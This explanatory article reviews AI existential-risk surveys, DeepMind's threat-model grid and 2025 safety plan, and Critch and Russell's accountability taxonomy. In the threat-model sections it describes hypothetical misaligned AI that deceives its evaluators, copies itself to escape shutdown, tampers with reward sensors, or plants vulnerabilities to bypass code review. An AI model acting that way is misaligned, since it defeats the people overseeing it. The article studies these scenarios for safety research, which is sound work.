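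The respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The organizers had asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which is a low bar for estimating existential risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer surveys of AI researchers perform a careful risk analysis. The low median suggests that many respondents to the 2021 survey would have shared his doubt about their own answers.

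In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. The organizers suggest that respondents may now expect some other catastrophe to happen first. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who started with Bostrom's scenario and later read four other detailed ones would have to shift some probability to them, even if Bostrom's argument still seemed as convincing as before. The figure also depends on respondents accurately remembering their earlier views.

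### Why the medians do not add up

If the five scenarios and "other" cover every case once, each person's answers should add up to 100%. But the six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. They don't have to add up to 100%, because the middle answer can come from a different person for each scenario.

A made-up survey with three respondents and three scenarios shows how this works.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | A and B together |
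|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Respondent 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Respondent 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

In this example, each respondent's answers add up to 100%, but the medians of A, B and C add up to only 30%. Each respondent has one strong favourite, and the median doesn't depend on how high the favourite's number is. The means do, so they add up to 100%. In the real survey, the means add up to between 100% and 115%. Some people skipped scenarios they hadn't thought about, so a slightly different group answered each item, which could explain any excess.

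Superintelligence, influence-seeking AIs and easy-to-measure goals all involve misaligned AI that ends up controlling the future. The medians for these three scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%, but when the organizers added up each respondent's three answers and took the median of those totals, they got 50%. Respondents agreed more that misaligned AI would cause trouble than on how it would happen. The three means fit this reading, since they add up to between 45% and 54%.

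The headline result depends on how the organizers grouped the scenarios. "Other" ranked first because the three misalignment scenarios were listed separately, but as one category they would have been the clear leader at 50%. Neither grouping is wrong, but a reader who saw only the medians could easily conclude that experts had lost interest in misaligned AI, when the typical respondent still gave it half of the probability. The half given to other scenarios is also notable, because most discussion of existential risk from AI among these researchers was about misaligned systems.

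### What a large "other" category means

Respondents gave "other" a mean of 25%, which indicates that they did not think the five scenarios were exhaustive. This is not very surprising, because the organizers had chosen the five for their prominence. A list chosen the same way in 2014 might have contained little besides Superintelligence.

Several of the early routes would have to go in "other". A nuclear exchange started by a fault in an automated command system isn't war as the survey defines it, because no human has acted deliberately. A takeover by a single AI across several decades is too slow for "Superintelligence", and it doesn't fit "influence-seeking AIs" because that scenario involves more than one AI. If human labour becomes worthless and people dwindle while every AI does exactly what its owner wants, none of the five descriptions fits very well.

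The "other" category, however, can cover any number of scenarios, so it shouldn't be treated as the most likely scenario. An estimate of 20% could mean one neglected route at 20% or twenty routes at 1% each. Some respondents may also have reserved a share for possibilities nobody has imagined, which is sensible but gives researchers nothing specific to study. Some clearly had definite ideas, because they described them in written comments, but most of those ideas had no public write-up. The organizers concluded that researchers should flesh out the neglected scenarios and look for new ones. This seems right, though even a longer list would presumably leave some probability on "other".

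### Does the definition include too little AI?

The organizers defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this definition includes catastrophes in which AI played no part. Suppose nobody has built human-level AI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year destroys civilization. If a well-aligned AI would have prevented the war, the catastrophe counts as "due to AI" because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently.

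The organizers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions. Another commenter thought that combining the two kinds of case was a serious error, because the danger of too much AI may call for stopping the research, while the danger of too little may call for funding more of it. The organizers answered that different decisions about AI would have avoided the disaster in both cases, and that they were asking what would go wrong, not what to do about it.

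That is a fair answer to the complaint about remedies, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count catastrophes that happen because AI arrived too late. The organizers guessed that the effect was small because most people never thought of them. Anyone who did count them probably put the probability under "other", since none of the five scenarios describes such a catastrophe. This makes the contents of "other", the largest category, the least certain.

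A third commenter tried to use the results to set priorities. He matched each scenario to a field of research and calculated that, judging only by the size of the problem, work on cooperation would be about half as valuable as work on the harder kind of alignment. Clarke and his co-authors advised against this because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlap, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. Better cooperation between rivals, for instance, probably makes both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The commenter replied that uncertain estimates are still worth using if nobody has better ones. That is a fair answer to the objection about uncertainty, but matching scenarios to fields would be unreliable even if every probability were exact.

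### A selected group in 2020

The survey sampled people who had chosen careers in AI safety or governance, and people who find the subject implausible are unlikely to choose those careers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post that draws on the unpublished full version, puts the respondents' median estimate of the overall risk at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. The conditional question avoids some of this bias because it doesn't ask whether a catastrophe is likely, but it can't remove all of it, since people who joined the field after reading Bostrom may know his scenario better than the others.

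According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy work worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and people in technical work worried more about AI systems that optimize for the wrong thing. The differences were small, on the order of 10% against 15%. The blog's author was surprised that war and misuse did not rank well above the other scenarios overall, reasoning that people could destroy the world with AI's help before any of the more futuristic scenarios occurred.

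The answers also date from more than two years before ChatGPT, so the same 75 people might give different numbers today. The organizers said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so patterns they noticed afterwards deserve some extra caution.

### Later surveys that compare routes

Most later surveys measure the total probability of catastrophe. Since 2016, for example, AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and it describes its latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The best-known result, reported in Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), is a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. These totals don't show which route respondents consider most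 likely.

The largest recent comparison of separate risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 categories of risk from *The AI risk repository* would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Each expert rated only the categories they knew about. Dangerous AI capabilities came first at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, concentration of power at 18.0%, and competition between developers at 16.6%.

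These numbers can't be compared directly with the 2020 ones. Saeri and colleagues count as catastrophic anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The categories also overlap by design. For example, an AI that helps to make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each. Those chances add up to at least 180%, so the risks can't be treated as mutually exclusive. Saeri and colleagues warn that the study did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. The study does suggest that specialists in 2025 took concentration of power, which had no scenario of its own in 2020, about as seriously as the more familiar dangers.

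Researchers outside the safety field often worry more about other harms. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is consistent with the 2020 results, because a person can worry mainly about harms that are already happening and still think that a misaligned system would be the most likely cause if AI did destroy humanity.

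The newest survey to ask about causes, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), questioned 241 language models instead of people. It asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and for the most likely primary cause if either occurred. The four options came from a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI. Rogue AI accounted for 88% of the answers, the AI race for 10%, organizational failures for 1% and malicious use for 0% after rounding.

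The design of the question could explain much of why this consensus looks so much stronger than the one in 2020. A respondent who gives rogue AI 40% and each of the other three causes 20% will pick rogue AI every time, so getting 88% of the answers doesn't mean rogue AI has an 88% probability. The question also had no "other" option, and its rogue AI category was broad, covering flawed goals, power-seeking and deception, most of which Clarke and his co-authors had divided among three scenarios. The models were trained on what people have written about AI risk, probably including surveys like these, and Kauk cautions that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The answers are better evidence of which route dominates the literature than of which route is most probable.

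## Google DeepMind's reviews of threat models

In the 2021 survey, the typical respondent gave misaligned AI half of the probability, divided among three scenarios. In November 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, examined misalignment more closely. In *Threat Model Literature Review*, Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) summarized ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe and listed the strengths and weaknesses of each. In a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, they sorted the ten into a grid and added the account they found most plausible. In 2025, the company published a much longer paper with a different scheme, which includes misuse and sets aside most failures that arise between systems.

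*The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, a set of slides by Shah, who co-wrote the review, divides a *threat model* into two parts. The *development model* explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Shah uses loosely for any powerful AI system. The *risk model* explains how the AGI then causes a catastrophe. The older story about an AI that maximizes a fixed goal has only a risk model. It explains why such a system would seek resources and try to survive, but not how anybody would come to build one, so it's hard to estimate how likely the story is. The prediction that AGI will grow out of language models is only a development model. On its own, it gives no reason to expect a disaster and no hint of what to fix.

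### Two causes and two paths

The first axis of the grid is the technical cause of the misalignment. *Specification gaming* means that training rewarded the wrong behaviour. For example, a model that earns rewards for human approval may learn to play down evidence of its own mistakes. DeepMind counts a failure as specification gaming if it involves training feedback that did not reward exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose.

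*Goal misgeneralization* can happen even when the feedback is perfect. The system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behaviour in new situations. In an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a game-playing agent gets a reward only when it collects a coin. It learns to head for the end of the level, because that is where the coin was in training. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still competently reaches the end of the level. A system that breaks down in a new situation is not an example of goal misgeneralization, because it no longer pursues any goal well.

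The two causes can occur together. DeepMind also admits that, under its definition, a single bad reward among a huge number makes a failure specification gaming, even if that reward made no difference. Since human raters always make some mistakes, a strict reader could classify failures in almost any real system as specification gaming.

The second axis is the path from misalignment to catastrophe. In *misaligned power-seeking*, an AI seeks power because power helps with whatever else it is trying to do. The example in Shah's own threat model, which first appeared in the review, is an AI that rates plans by how many paperclips they produce. If it spends its designers' money on a million paperclips, the designers notice and switch it off. If it behaves well while secretly looking for a way into other data centres, then copies itself and makes sure nobody can stop it, it can make vastly more.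 It therefore rates the second plan higher, although its goal has nothing to do with power.

The other path is the *interaction of multiple systems*. A threat model belongs in this category if the harm comes from complicated interactions between AI systems that people depend on and can't easily stop or replace. The presence of many systems isn't enough, because DeepMind expected that in any realistic future.

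| Path to catastrophe | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and co-authors | Carlsmith, Christiano (Part 2), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of multiple systems | Critch, Christiano (Part 1) | None | None |

### Why the models sit where they do

Half of the ten models share one cell. Ajeya Cotra's describes training in particular detail. In her story, an AI company racing its competitors trains a powerful model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, taking only basic precautions. Alex works out that it is a machine-learning model and what its evaluators want to see, and it earns the best ratings by appearing well behaved and deceiving them when that helps. This is specification gaming, because the evaluators reward the deception. Many copies of Alex later take over scientific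 research. By then its goal may still be reward or may be something else, depending on how its training generalized. Either way, Alex can pursue the goal better if humans can't interfere. The story therefore needs only one of the two causes, and DeepMind thinks the same is true of all five models in this cell.

Joseph Carlsmith's report is in the same cell because he thinks nobody knows how to specify the right objective or how to make sure a system learns it. He breaks the case for AI risk into six claims, the first being that it will be feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the value of power. Multiplying his probabilities gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and he would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios that break his assumptions. Sotala had wanted to get away from conjunctive arguments like this one. Kenton and colleagues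 suspect that multiplying probabilities this way biases the total downward, because people rarely give any single step a probability close to 100%.

Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" depends on goal misgeneralization. He predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point extend to mastery of fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that the techniques that had kept its behaviour in line will fail at about the same time. He thinks being effective has a coherent structure that an AI can discover, but that this structure doesn't determine which goals the AI pursues. Kenton and colleagues weren't sure whether specification gaming also plays a part. They thought the argument relied heavily on an analogy with human evolution, and they saw limited evidence of such jumps in ability in existing systems.

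The threat model from Michael Cohen and his co-authors is the only one in its cell. Suppose an AI is rewarded for keeping a room at a set temperature, as measured by a sensor. At first it can't tell whether the reward depends on the room's temperature or on the number the sensor shows. A sufficiently advanced agent would experiment, learn that the reward depends on the number, and tamper with the sensor. It would then try to protect this arrangement. In reply to criticism that this last step was weak, Cohen argued that more energy and resources always make the arrangement a little more secure, and that people need some of those resources to survive.

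In Critch's story, in the lower row, automated companies maximize production, trade with one another and gradually use up things that humans need, such as farmland and drinking water. The first part of Christiano's essay, also in this row, is the survey's "easy-to-measure goals" scenario. Both count as specification gaming because the systems do well by the measures people gave them, but those measures are wrong. Christiano's later comments suggest that he imagined power-seeking in his story too. Part of the reason it is in this row is that Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because that version differed most from the other models.

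DeepMind's team treated the two empty cells as a possible gap in the literature and hoped somebody would fill it. The cells may also be empty just because of the sample, since the team reviewed popular writings and admitted that it hadn't analysed the multiple-systems case much.

### Are two causes enough?

DeepMind's placement of Cohen is doubtful. If the sensor works properly throughout training, every reward is the one a well-motivated AI would have earned, so by DeepMind's test the feedback was good and the later tampering is goal misgeneralization. Tampering is specification gaming only if the agent does it during training and is rewarded for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Cohen wrote under the review that the question of the room or the sensor was "fundamentally about goal (mis)generalization".

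The categories of cause are also rather coarse. Goal misgeneralization covers quite different arguments from Soares and Evan Hubinger. Soares worries about techniques that never really set the AI's goal, while Hubinger worries about an AI that knows what its designers want and acts as if it wanted the same. He compares this AI to Blaise Pascal, who in the analogy obeys the Bible only to avoid Hell, and contrasts it with Martin Luther, who cares about following the Bible. Hubinger's remedy is to inspect the model's goals early in training, before it learns to deceive. That would probably do little about a goal that diverges from the intended one much later, as in Soares's story. Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, needs only some source of misalignment, and it doesn't much matter which.

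Even people who like the grid have trouble placing some threat models in it. One commenter, who endorsed the grid and used it in talks, wanted to add another model by Soares, in which honesty is hard to separate from general ability. The commenter would probably have put it under specification gaming but could also see a case for goal misgeneralization.

After Cohen objected to the criticisms of his paper, Kenton and colleagues added a note explaining that they had judged each model by how well it helped them generate and prioritize alignment research. They did not mean the review's lists of weaknesses as all-things-considered verdicts, so a model could do badly by this standard and still be correct. Cohen, for example, says little in his argument about how anyone will build AGI. He considered this a strength because it makes the argument more general. The reviewers agreed that it was partly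 a strength, but they also listed it as a weakness because it makes the argument harder to turn into a research project.

### The team's consensus model

The reviewers also asked themselves which threat model would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. Their answer is roughly this:

1. Developers scale up large neural networks and fine-tune them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards the outputs people prefer. They reach AGI without many more fundamental innovations.
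2. Some of the feedback is wrong, and some of the goals that the system learns generalize badly. The second problem contributes a bit more than the first.
3. Training produces a system that compares the outcomes of possible plans and picks the best one by a measure its designers did not intend. Perhaps this happens mainly during RLHF, because those tasks benefit more from planning than the earlier training does.
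4. The system seeks power, because power helps it do well by that measure.
5. It pretends to be aligned. Developers don't catch it, and looking inside the network to check is hard.
6. Important people don't understand the warning signs, and society responds inadequately.

Cotra's is the closest of the ten. The team noted that its answer doesn't depend on how likely such a catastrophe is, so it resembles the conditional probabilities in the 2021 survey. Shah, for one, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that he had several separate reasons for thinking catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen.

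DeepMind concluded that alignment researchers agree more about the sources of risk than their disputes suggest, but still disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as a solution. Half of the models fall in one cell, which is some evidence of agreement about the sources of risk, though broad cells make agreement easier to find. Step 5 seems less settled than the rest. The commenter who endorsed the consensus model was still uncertain whether deceptive alignment would arise in large language models. Step 6 is about human institutions, which the grid has no axis for.

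Before sorting the threat models, the team also limited them to those in which the main source of risk is technical, rather than poor human decisions about how to use AI. This excludes misuse, war and every other route that doesn't begin with misalignment. The grid has no cell for a terrorist who uses an obedient model, or for a government whose drones start a war by following orders. DeepMind acknowledged that there were other plausible paths. The grid can't show whether misalignment is more dangerous than misuse, because every threat model in it begins with misalignment.

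### The four areas of the 2025 paper

By 2025, DeepMind had merged with another Google laboratory to become Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's research plan for preventing severe harm, which it defines as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The paper sets no exact threshold, but it includes existential catastrophes and excludes the crash of a self-driving car. It describes four areas of risk.

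| Area | What happens | Example | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses an AI to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | An AI gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realizing it | An AI that runs a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance | No |
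| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and people gradually lose control | No |

Shah and colleagues distinguish the areas mainly by which actor, if any, intends harm, because they wanted to group risks that need similar remedies. For the same reason, they don't treat loss of control as a separate area. If somebody deliberately sets an AI loose, the case belongs under misuse because the remedies resemble those against terrorists. An AI that escapes against everyone's wishes belongs under misalignment, and a gradual handover of control is a structural risk. Most failures of what Critch and Krueger call multi/multi delegation also fall under structural risks.

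The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI to "know" something, and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They count an AI as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the AI couldn't put it into words. A joke about death to a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the model about the funeral. If a model rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority, that is misalignment, because the reason is inside the model. The paper's overview describes misalignment as the area in which "the AI is an adversary", which fits a scheming AI much better than a biased loan model.

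Shah and colleagues say that the four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and don't cover everything. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help steal a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse. One gap is the developer who wants to do harm, which Yampolskiy considered the most dangerous case. Misuse and misalignment both require harm against the developer's intent, so on a strict reading this developer fits neither. The omission is understandable in a developer's plan for its own systems, but it would be awkward in a general list of dangers.

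Fast failures among several systems are also hard to classify. In the paper's fuller account of structural risks, the cause must last long enough to give people plenty of time to counteract it. The flash crash of 2010 was over quickly, so it counts as structural only if one includes the years when firms were adopting trading algorithms.

### Why the plan covers only two areas

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think them much less likely to cause severe harm. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary testing and gradual deployment should catch most problems, and defences against attackers should also stop many accidents. Shah and colleagues allow two exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might invent something destructive without realizing it, and armed forces might deploy unreliable systems because they fear falling behind. The military exception is fairly large,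 since competition weakens the caution that makes accidents rare elsewhere. The simplest remedy they propose is to keep AI out of settings where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, but a developer can't always enforce that on its own.

They leave out structural risks for a different reason. These risks are a much bigger category, each tends to need its own solution, and the solutions often involve new norms or institutions that a company can't create by itself. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work. Their choice of two areas therefore reflects what they think a laboratory can work on, not a ranking of all four by danger.

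The paper proposes different defences against misuse and misalignment, both of which involve an adversary. To prevent misuse, the company tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if so, restricts who can use them. It does this under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. To address misalignment, it first tries to train the model to have the right goals, using AI to help people judge outputs that they couldn't evaluate alone. In case that fails, it limits the model's access and monitors it closely, as it would an untrusted employee.

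Richard Ngo questions this division in a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. As AI systems become agents, he argues, people will misuse them by telling them to act on their own. A misused AI and a misaligned one will then look much the same, and how they started may not be the most important thing about them. His argument partly holds for the second line of defence, because monitoring and access controls can stop a harmful action whoever wanted it. It is weaker for the first. Better training might give a model the right goals, but it won't stop a thief who steals the model and retrains it, and checking who the users are won't stop a harmful plan that no user asked for.

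The plan leaves out some early routes because it assumes that AI development will continue much as it has. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, said in episode 45 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) that uploaded human brains would fall outside this assumption. The plan also defers risks from superintelligence and from an AI that edits its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers expect to see such capabilities coming early enough to prepare, because they expect no large jumps in ability without large increases in computing power or research effort. They also think AI could speed up research so much that gradual progress takes very little calendar time. In that case, AI would have to speed up safety research as well.

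### How the two schemes compare

| | 2022 posts | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Published accounts of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | Ways in which AI could severely harm humanity |
| Sorting rule | Technical cause, and path to catastrophe | Which actor, if any, means harm |
| Purpose | Find and rank research projects | Match each risk to its remedies |
| Misuse | Outside the grid | One of two areas in the plan |
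| Interaction of many systems | One of two paths | Mostly structural, outside the plan |
| Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization | One axis of the grid | Two sources of misalignment |

Misuse gained the most prominence from the change, which also moved scenarios such as Critch's out of the research programme. The 2022 grid included them alongside power-seeking AI because both began with a badly specified goal. The 2025 rule sorted risks by who could fix them, and a single developer can't do much about an economy of competing firms.

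The 2025 paper keeps the two technical causes and shows how they can work together. In one of its scenarios, an AI writes code and earns rewards when human programmers accept its changes. The reward is flawed because reviewers sometimes accept bad code. The AI could learn to write good code or to get its changes accepted, and both goals fit its training fairly well. If it learns the second goal, it may behave well until it gets more permissions and less supervision, then slip in a vulnerability that lets it bypass review. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which models that had learned minor tricks, such as flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their rewards.

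Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment. They think advanced models are very likely to be able to plan, and that specification gaming is common and hard to avoid. They are least certain whether goal misgeneralization will produce harmful long-term goals, which they rate from "very unlikely to plausible". As of 2025, they had not observed it doing so. In 2022, the team gave goal misgeneralization slightly more weight than specification gaming, but that judgement assumed that a catastrophe had happened. The two assessments are consistent, because goal misgeneralization could be the most likely explanation for a catastrophe even if it is doubtful that it will produce harmful goals and a catastrophe is unlikely.

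### Other developers and later work

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* has a similar list, but it sets out the company's approach and doesn't review the literature. It gives three broad categories of failure: human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. The third roughly matches structural risks. OpenAI defines misuse partly by whether a use violates laws and democratic values, and includes censorship and surveillance by political actors. Google DeepMind's definition refers to the developer's intent, so whether the same surveillance counted as misuse would depend on the developer.

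Shah and colleagues consider a 2023 discussion by Anthropic closest to their own, though they put more emphasis on security, monitoring and training that holds up in new situations. They contrast both with a 2022 plan from OpenAI, which concentrated on automating alignment research. These documents mainly describe what a company intends to do, whereas DeepMind's 2022 review compared other people's arguments.

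Other writers have kept the two technical causes, sometimes under other names. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides misalignment into specification failures and generalization failures, which it says often make each other worse. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines Carlsmith's argument, also uses both causes but points out that misalignment in the ordinary sense can be trivial. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly anyone would need to worry about it. Specification gaming or goal misgeneralization could produce a trivial error like this as easily as a deadly one, so an argument for catastrophe also has to explain why the AI's goals would lead it to disempower people.

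## Critch and Russell's taxonomy by accountability and intent

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI", sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. These criteria concern only the people who made the technology, so they are narrower than the rule in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, which distinguishes risks mainly by which actor, if any, means harm.

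The paper came out in June 2023, a few weeks after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critch wrote in his forum post *TASRA* (2023) that the paper was partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, such as those in a recent exchange between the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio.

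### From extinction to societal-scale harm

Critch's 2020 report with Krueger covered only human extinction. The 2023 taxonomy covers *societal-scale harm*, meaning harm to a whole society rather than to particular people. Critch and Russell pointed to a similar distinction in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) 2022 draft framework for managing AI risk. The draft distinguished harm to individuals from harm to society and harm to large systems, such as finance or global supply chains. Critch and Russell reprinted a figure from the draft and marked the parts they considered societal-scale. They also count harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, but they don't say how widespread it must be.

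Critch and Russell justify the wider scope by arguing that racism, misinformation and election interference affect humanity's ability to function and survive, so anyone who cares about extinction should care about these problems too. This is plausible, but they don't try to show how large the effect is, and many societies have survived centuries of injustice.

The change brings in several things that the 2020 report excluded, including a worldwide surveillance state. It also brings in the flash crash of 2010, which took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The 2020 report used the crash only as an analogy for something worse, but the 2023 paper counts it as an example of societal-scale harm, even though people reversed the damage. Because reversible harm now counts, the tree doesn't need the concept of prepotence. The drawback is that the tree doesn't separate harms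 by severity, so a general rise in anxiety about email can belong to the same type as human extinction.

### A fault tree about people

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineering. In a *fault tree*, engineers start with the failure they want to avoid and draw branches from it for different conditions. Usually the condition is whether a particular part is working, but it can be more general, such as the surrounding temperature. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the ends of the branches cover every way the failure could happen.

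In this case, the failure is societal-scale harm from AI, and the conditions concern the creators of the technology.

| Question, in order | Answer that ends the search | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
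| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | No | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are they primarily state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| The same question | Yes | 6. State weaponization |

Every case gets exactly one type if each question has a yes-or-no answer. Critch and Russell point out that this doesn't make the scheme useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't help anyone understand them. They think a taxonomy is useful only insofar as it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They chose accountability because it bears on where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work.

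Critch hoped the paper would persuade a wider public that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks. The tree is a fairly good example, because readers who work through its first question have to consider disasters with no single author, which are easy to leave off a list. But the method is less useful here than in engineering, where a fault tree for a reactor can end at a valve that somebody can inspect. The branches of this tree end at broad headings, which can cover every possible disaster even if nobody has thought of most of them.

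### The six types

*Diffusion of responsibility* covers harm for which nobody is primarily accountable. In one of the paper's stories, scientists release an algorithm that predicts things about people from data that anyone can look up or buy. Employers use it to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and those arrests feed into its later predictions. A longer story, the "production web", extends this kind of failure to the whole economy.

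Critch and Russell compare the problem to lead in food. The amount in any one meal is too small to notice, but lead can slowly damage the mental health of a population. Regulators solved the lead problem by testing food, and Critch and Russell want something similar for algorithms. They also want an institution that monitors how computer systems interact worldwide, because auditing companies one at a time could miss harm that many companies cause together.

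*Bigger than expected* covers technology whose creators did not expect it to have a major impact. For example, a chatbot that gives advice about stress does well in a six-month trial. Its makers put a free version online, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often tells users to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. Friends discover that they have all received the same advice, so they take it more seriously and quit their jobs or courses together. The trial didn't reveal this because its participants didn't include whole groups of friends. One remedy is to make systems account for their own popularity, because a suggestion that helps one person, such as having lunch in Central Park, would ruin the park if a million copies of a bot each sent someone there.

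In *worse than expected*, the creators want a large effect but wrongly expect it to be good. For example, a company with a billion users releases an assistant that drafts their emails and privately explains its suggestions. The assistant learns from whether people send the drafts, and they send more of them when the explanations make them nervous about giving offence. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes secretive and easily offended. The company measured how much people used the product but never asked how they felt about their email.

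*Willful indifference* means that the creators expect a substantial risk but go ahead anyway, usually for profit. In the paper's example, a company's automated tests lead it to attract more users by causing them problems that only its own products solve. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit, but nobody can work out what the testing system is doing, so the auditors find no fault. Critch and Russell conclude that regulators should require systems that people can understand, since a company can otherwise use its own ignorance as an excuse.

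The last two types cover deliberate harm. Critch and Russell give no stories for criminals, because they consider these easy enough to imagine. For states, the main danger is war, in which drones kill people on a large scale, although they could in theory fight bloodless battles with one another. Critch and Russell suggest that AI might help negotiate peace treaties. This proposal is slightly awkward because one of their "worse than expected" stories is about AI mediators that satisfy the diplomats but make treaties ever more complicated and gradually cause more wars.

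### Following one leak down the tree

The story that best shows the procedure is about a social media company that wants software to detect hate speech. Its researchers train a text generator to produce a large amount of artificial hate speech for testing, and the generator turns out to be quite creative. The collection leaks onto the internet, where people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults".

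The first question is whether the technology's creators are a unified group, and the company is one. The second is whether they expected the technology to have a major impact on society. The researchers didn't, because they made the insults for internal tests, so the case belongs under "bigger than expected".

If the creators' beliefs or aims had been different, a similar flood of insults would belong elsewhere.

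| Change to the story | Type |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of unconnected volunteers build the generator, with nobody in charge | 1 |
| None | 2 |
| The company publishes the collection to transform moderation everywhere, and expects no serious harm | 3 |
| Managers know that a leak is likely and would be very harmful, but don't want to pay for security | 4 |
| An extremist group builds the generator to incite violence | 5 |
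| A government builds it to turn a rival country's citizens against one another | 6 |

The result also depends on what counts as "the technology", and Critch and Russell don't say how to decide that. If it is the text generator, the case is Type 2. If it is the whole project, it includes the detection software that the generator was a step towards, and a large social media company might well expect that software to have a major impact. The case then passes the second question and stops at the third, which makes it "worse than expected".

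Timing causes a similar problem. In the 2020 tree, the questions about what the developers recognized referred to the period before the technology was both deployed and dangerous. The 2023 questions don't specify a period. The company in the testing story may have expected no harm when it started its experiments, but it carried on after its own employees warned it about the harm. The case could therefore begin as Type 3 and become Type 4 without any change to the software. This may be the right result for a scheme about accountability, because a company that ignores a warning is more to blame than one that never had a warning. But then each classification needs a date, and the scheme needs a rule for whose beliefs count when the employees and the managers disagree.

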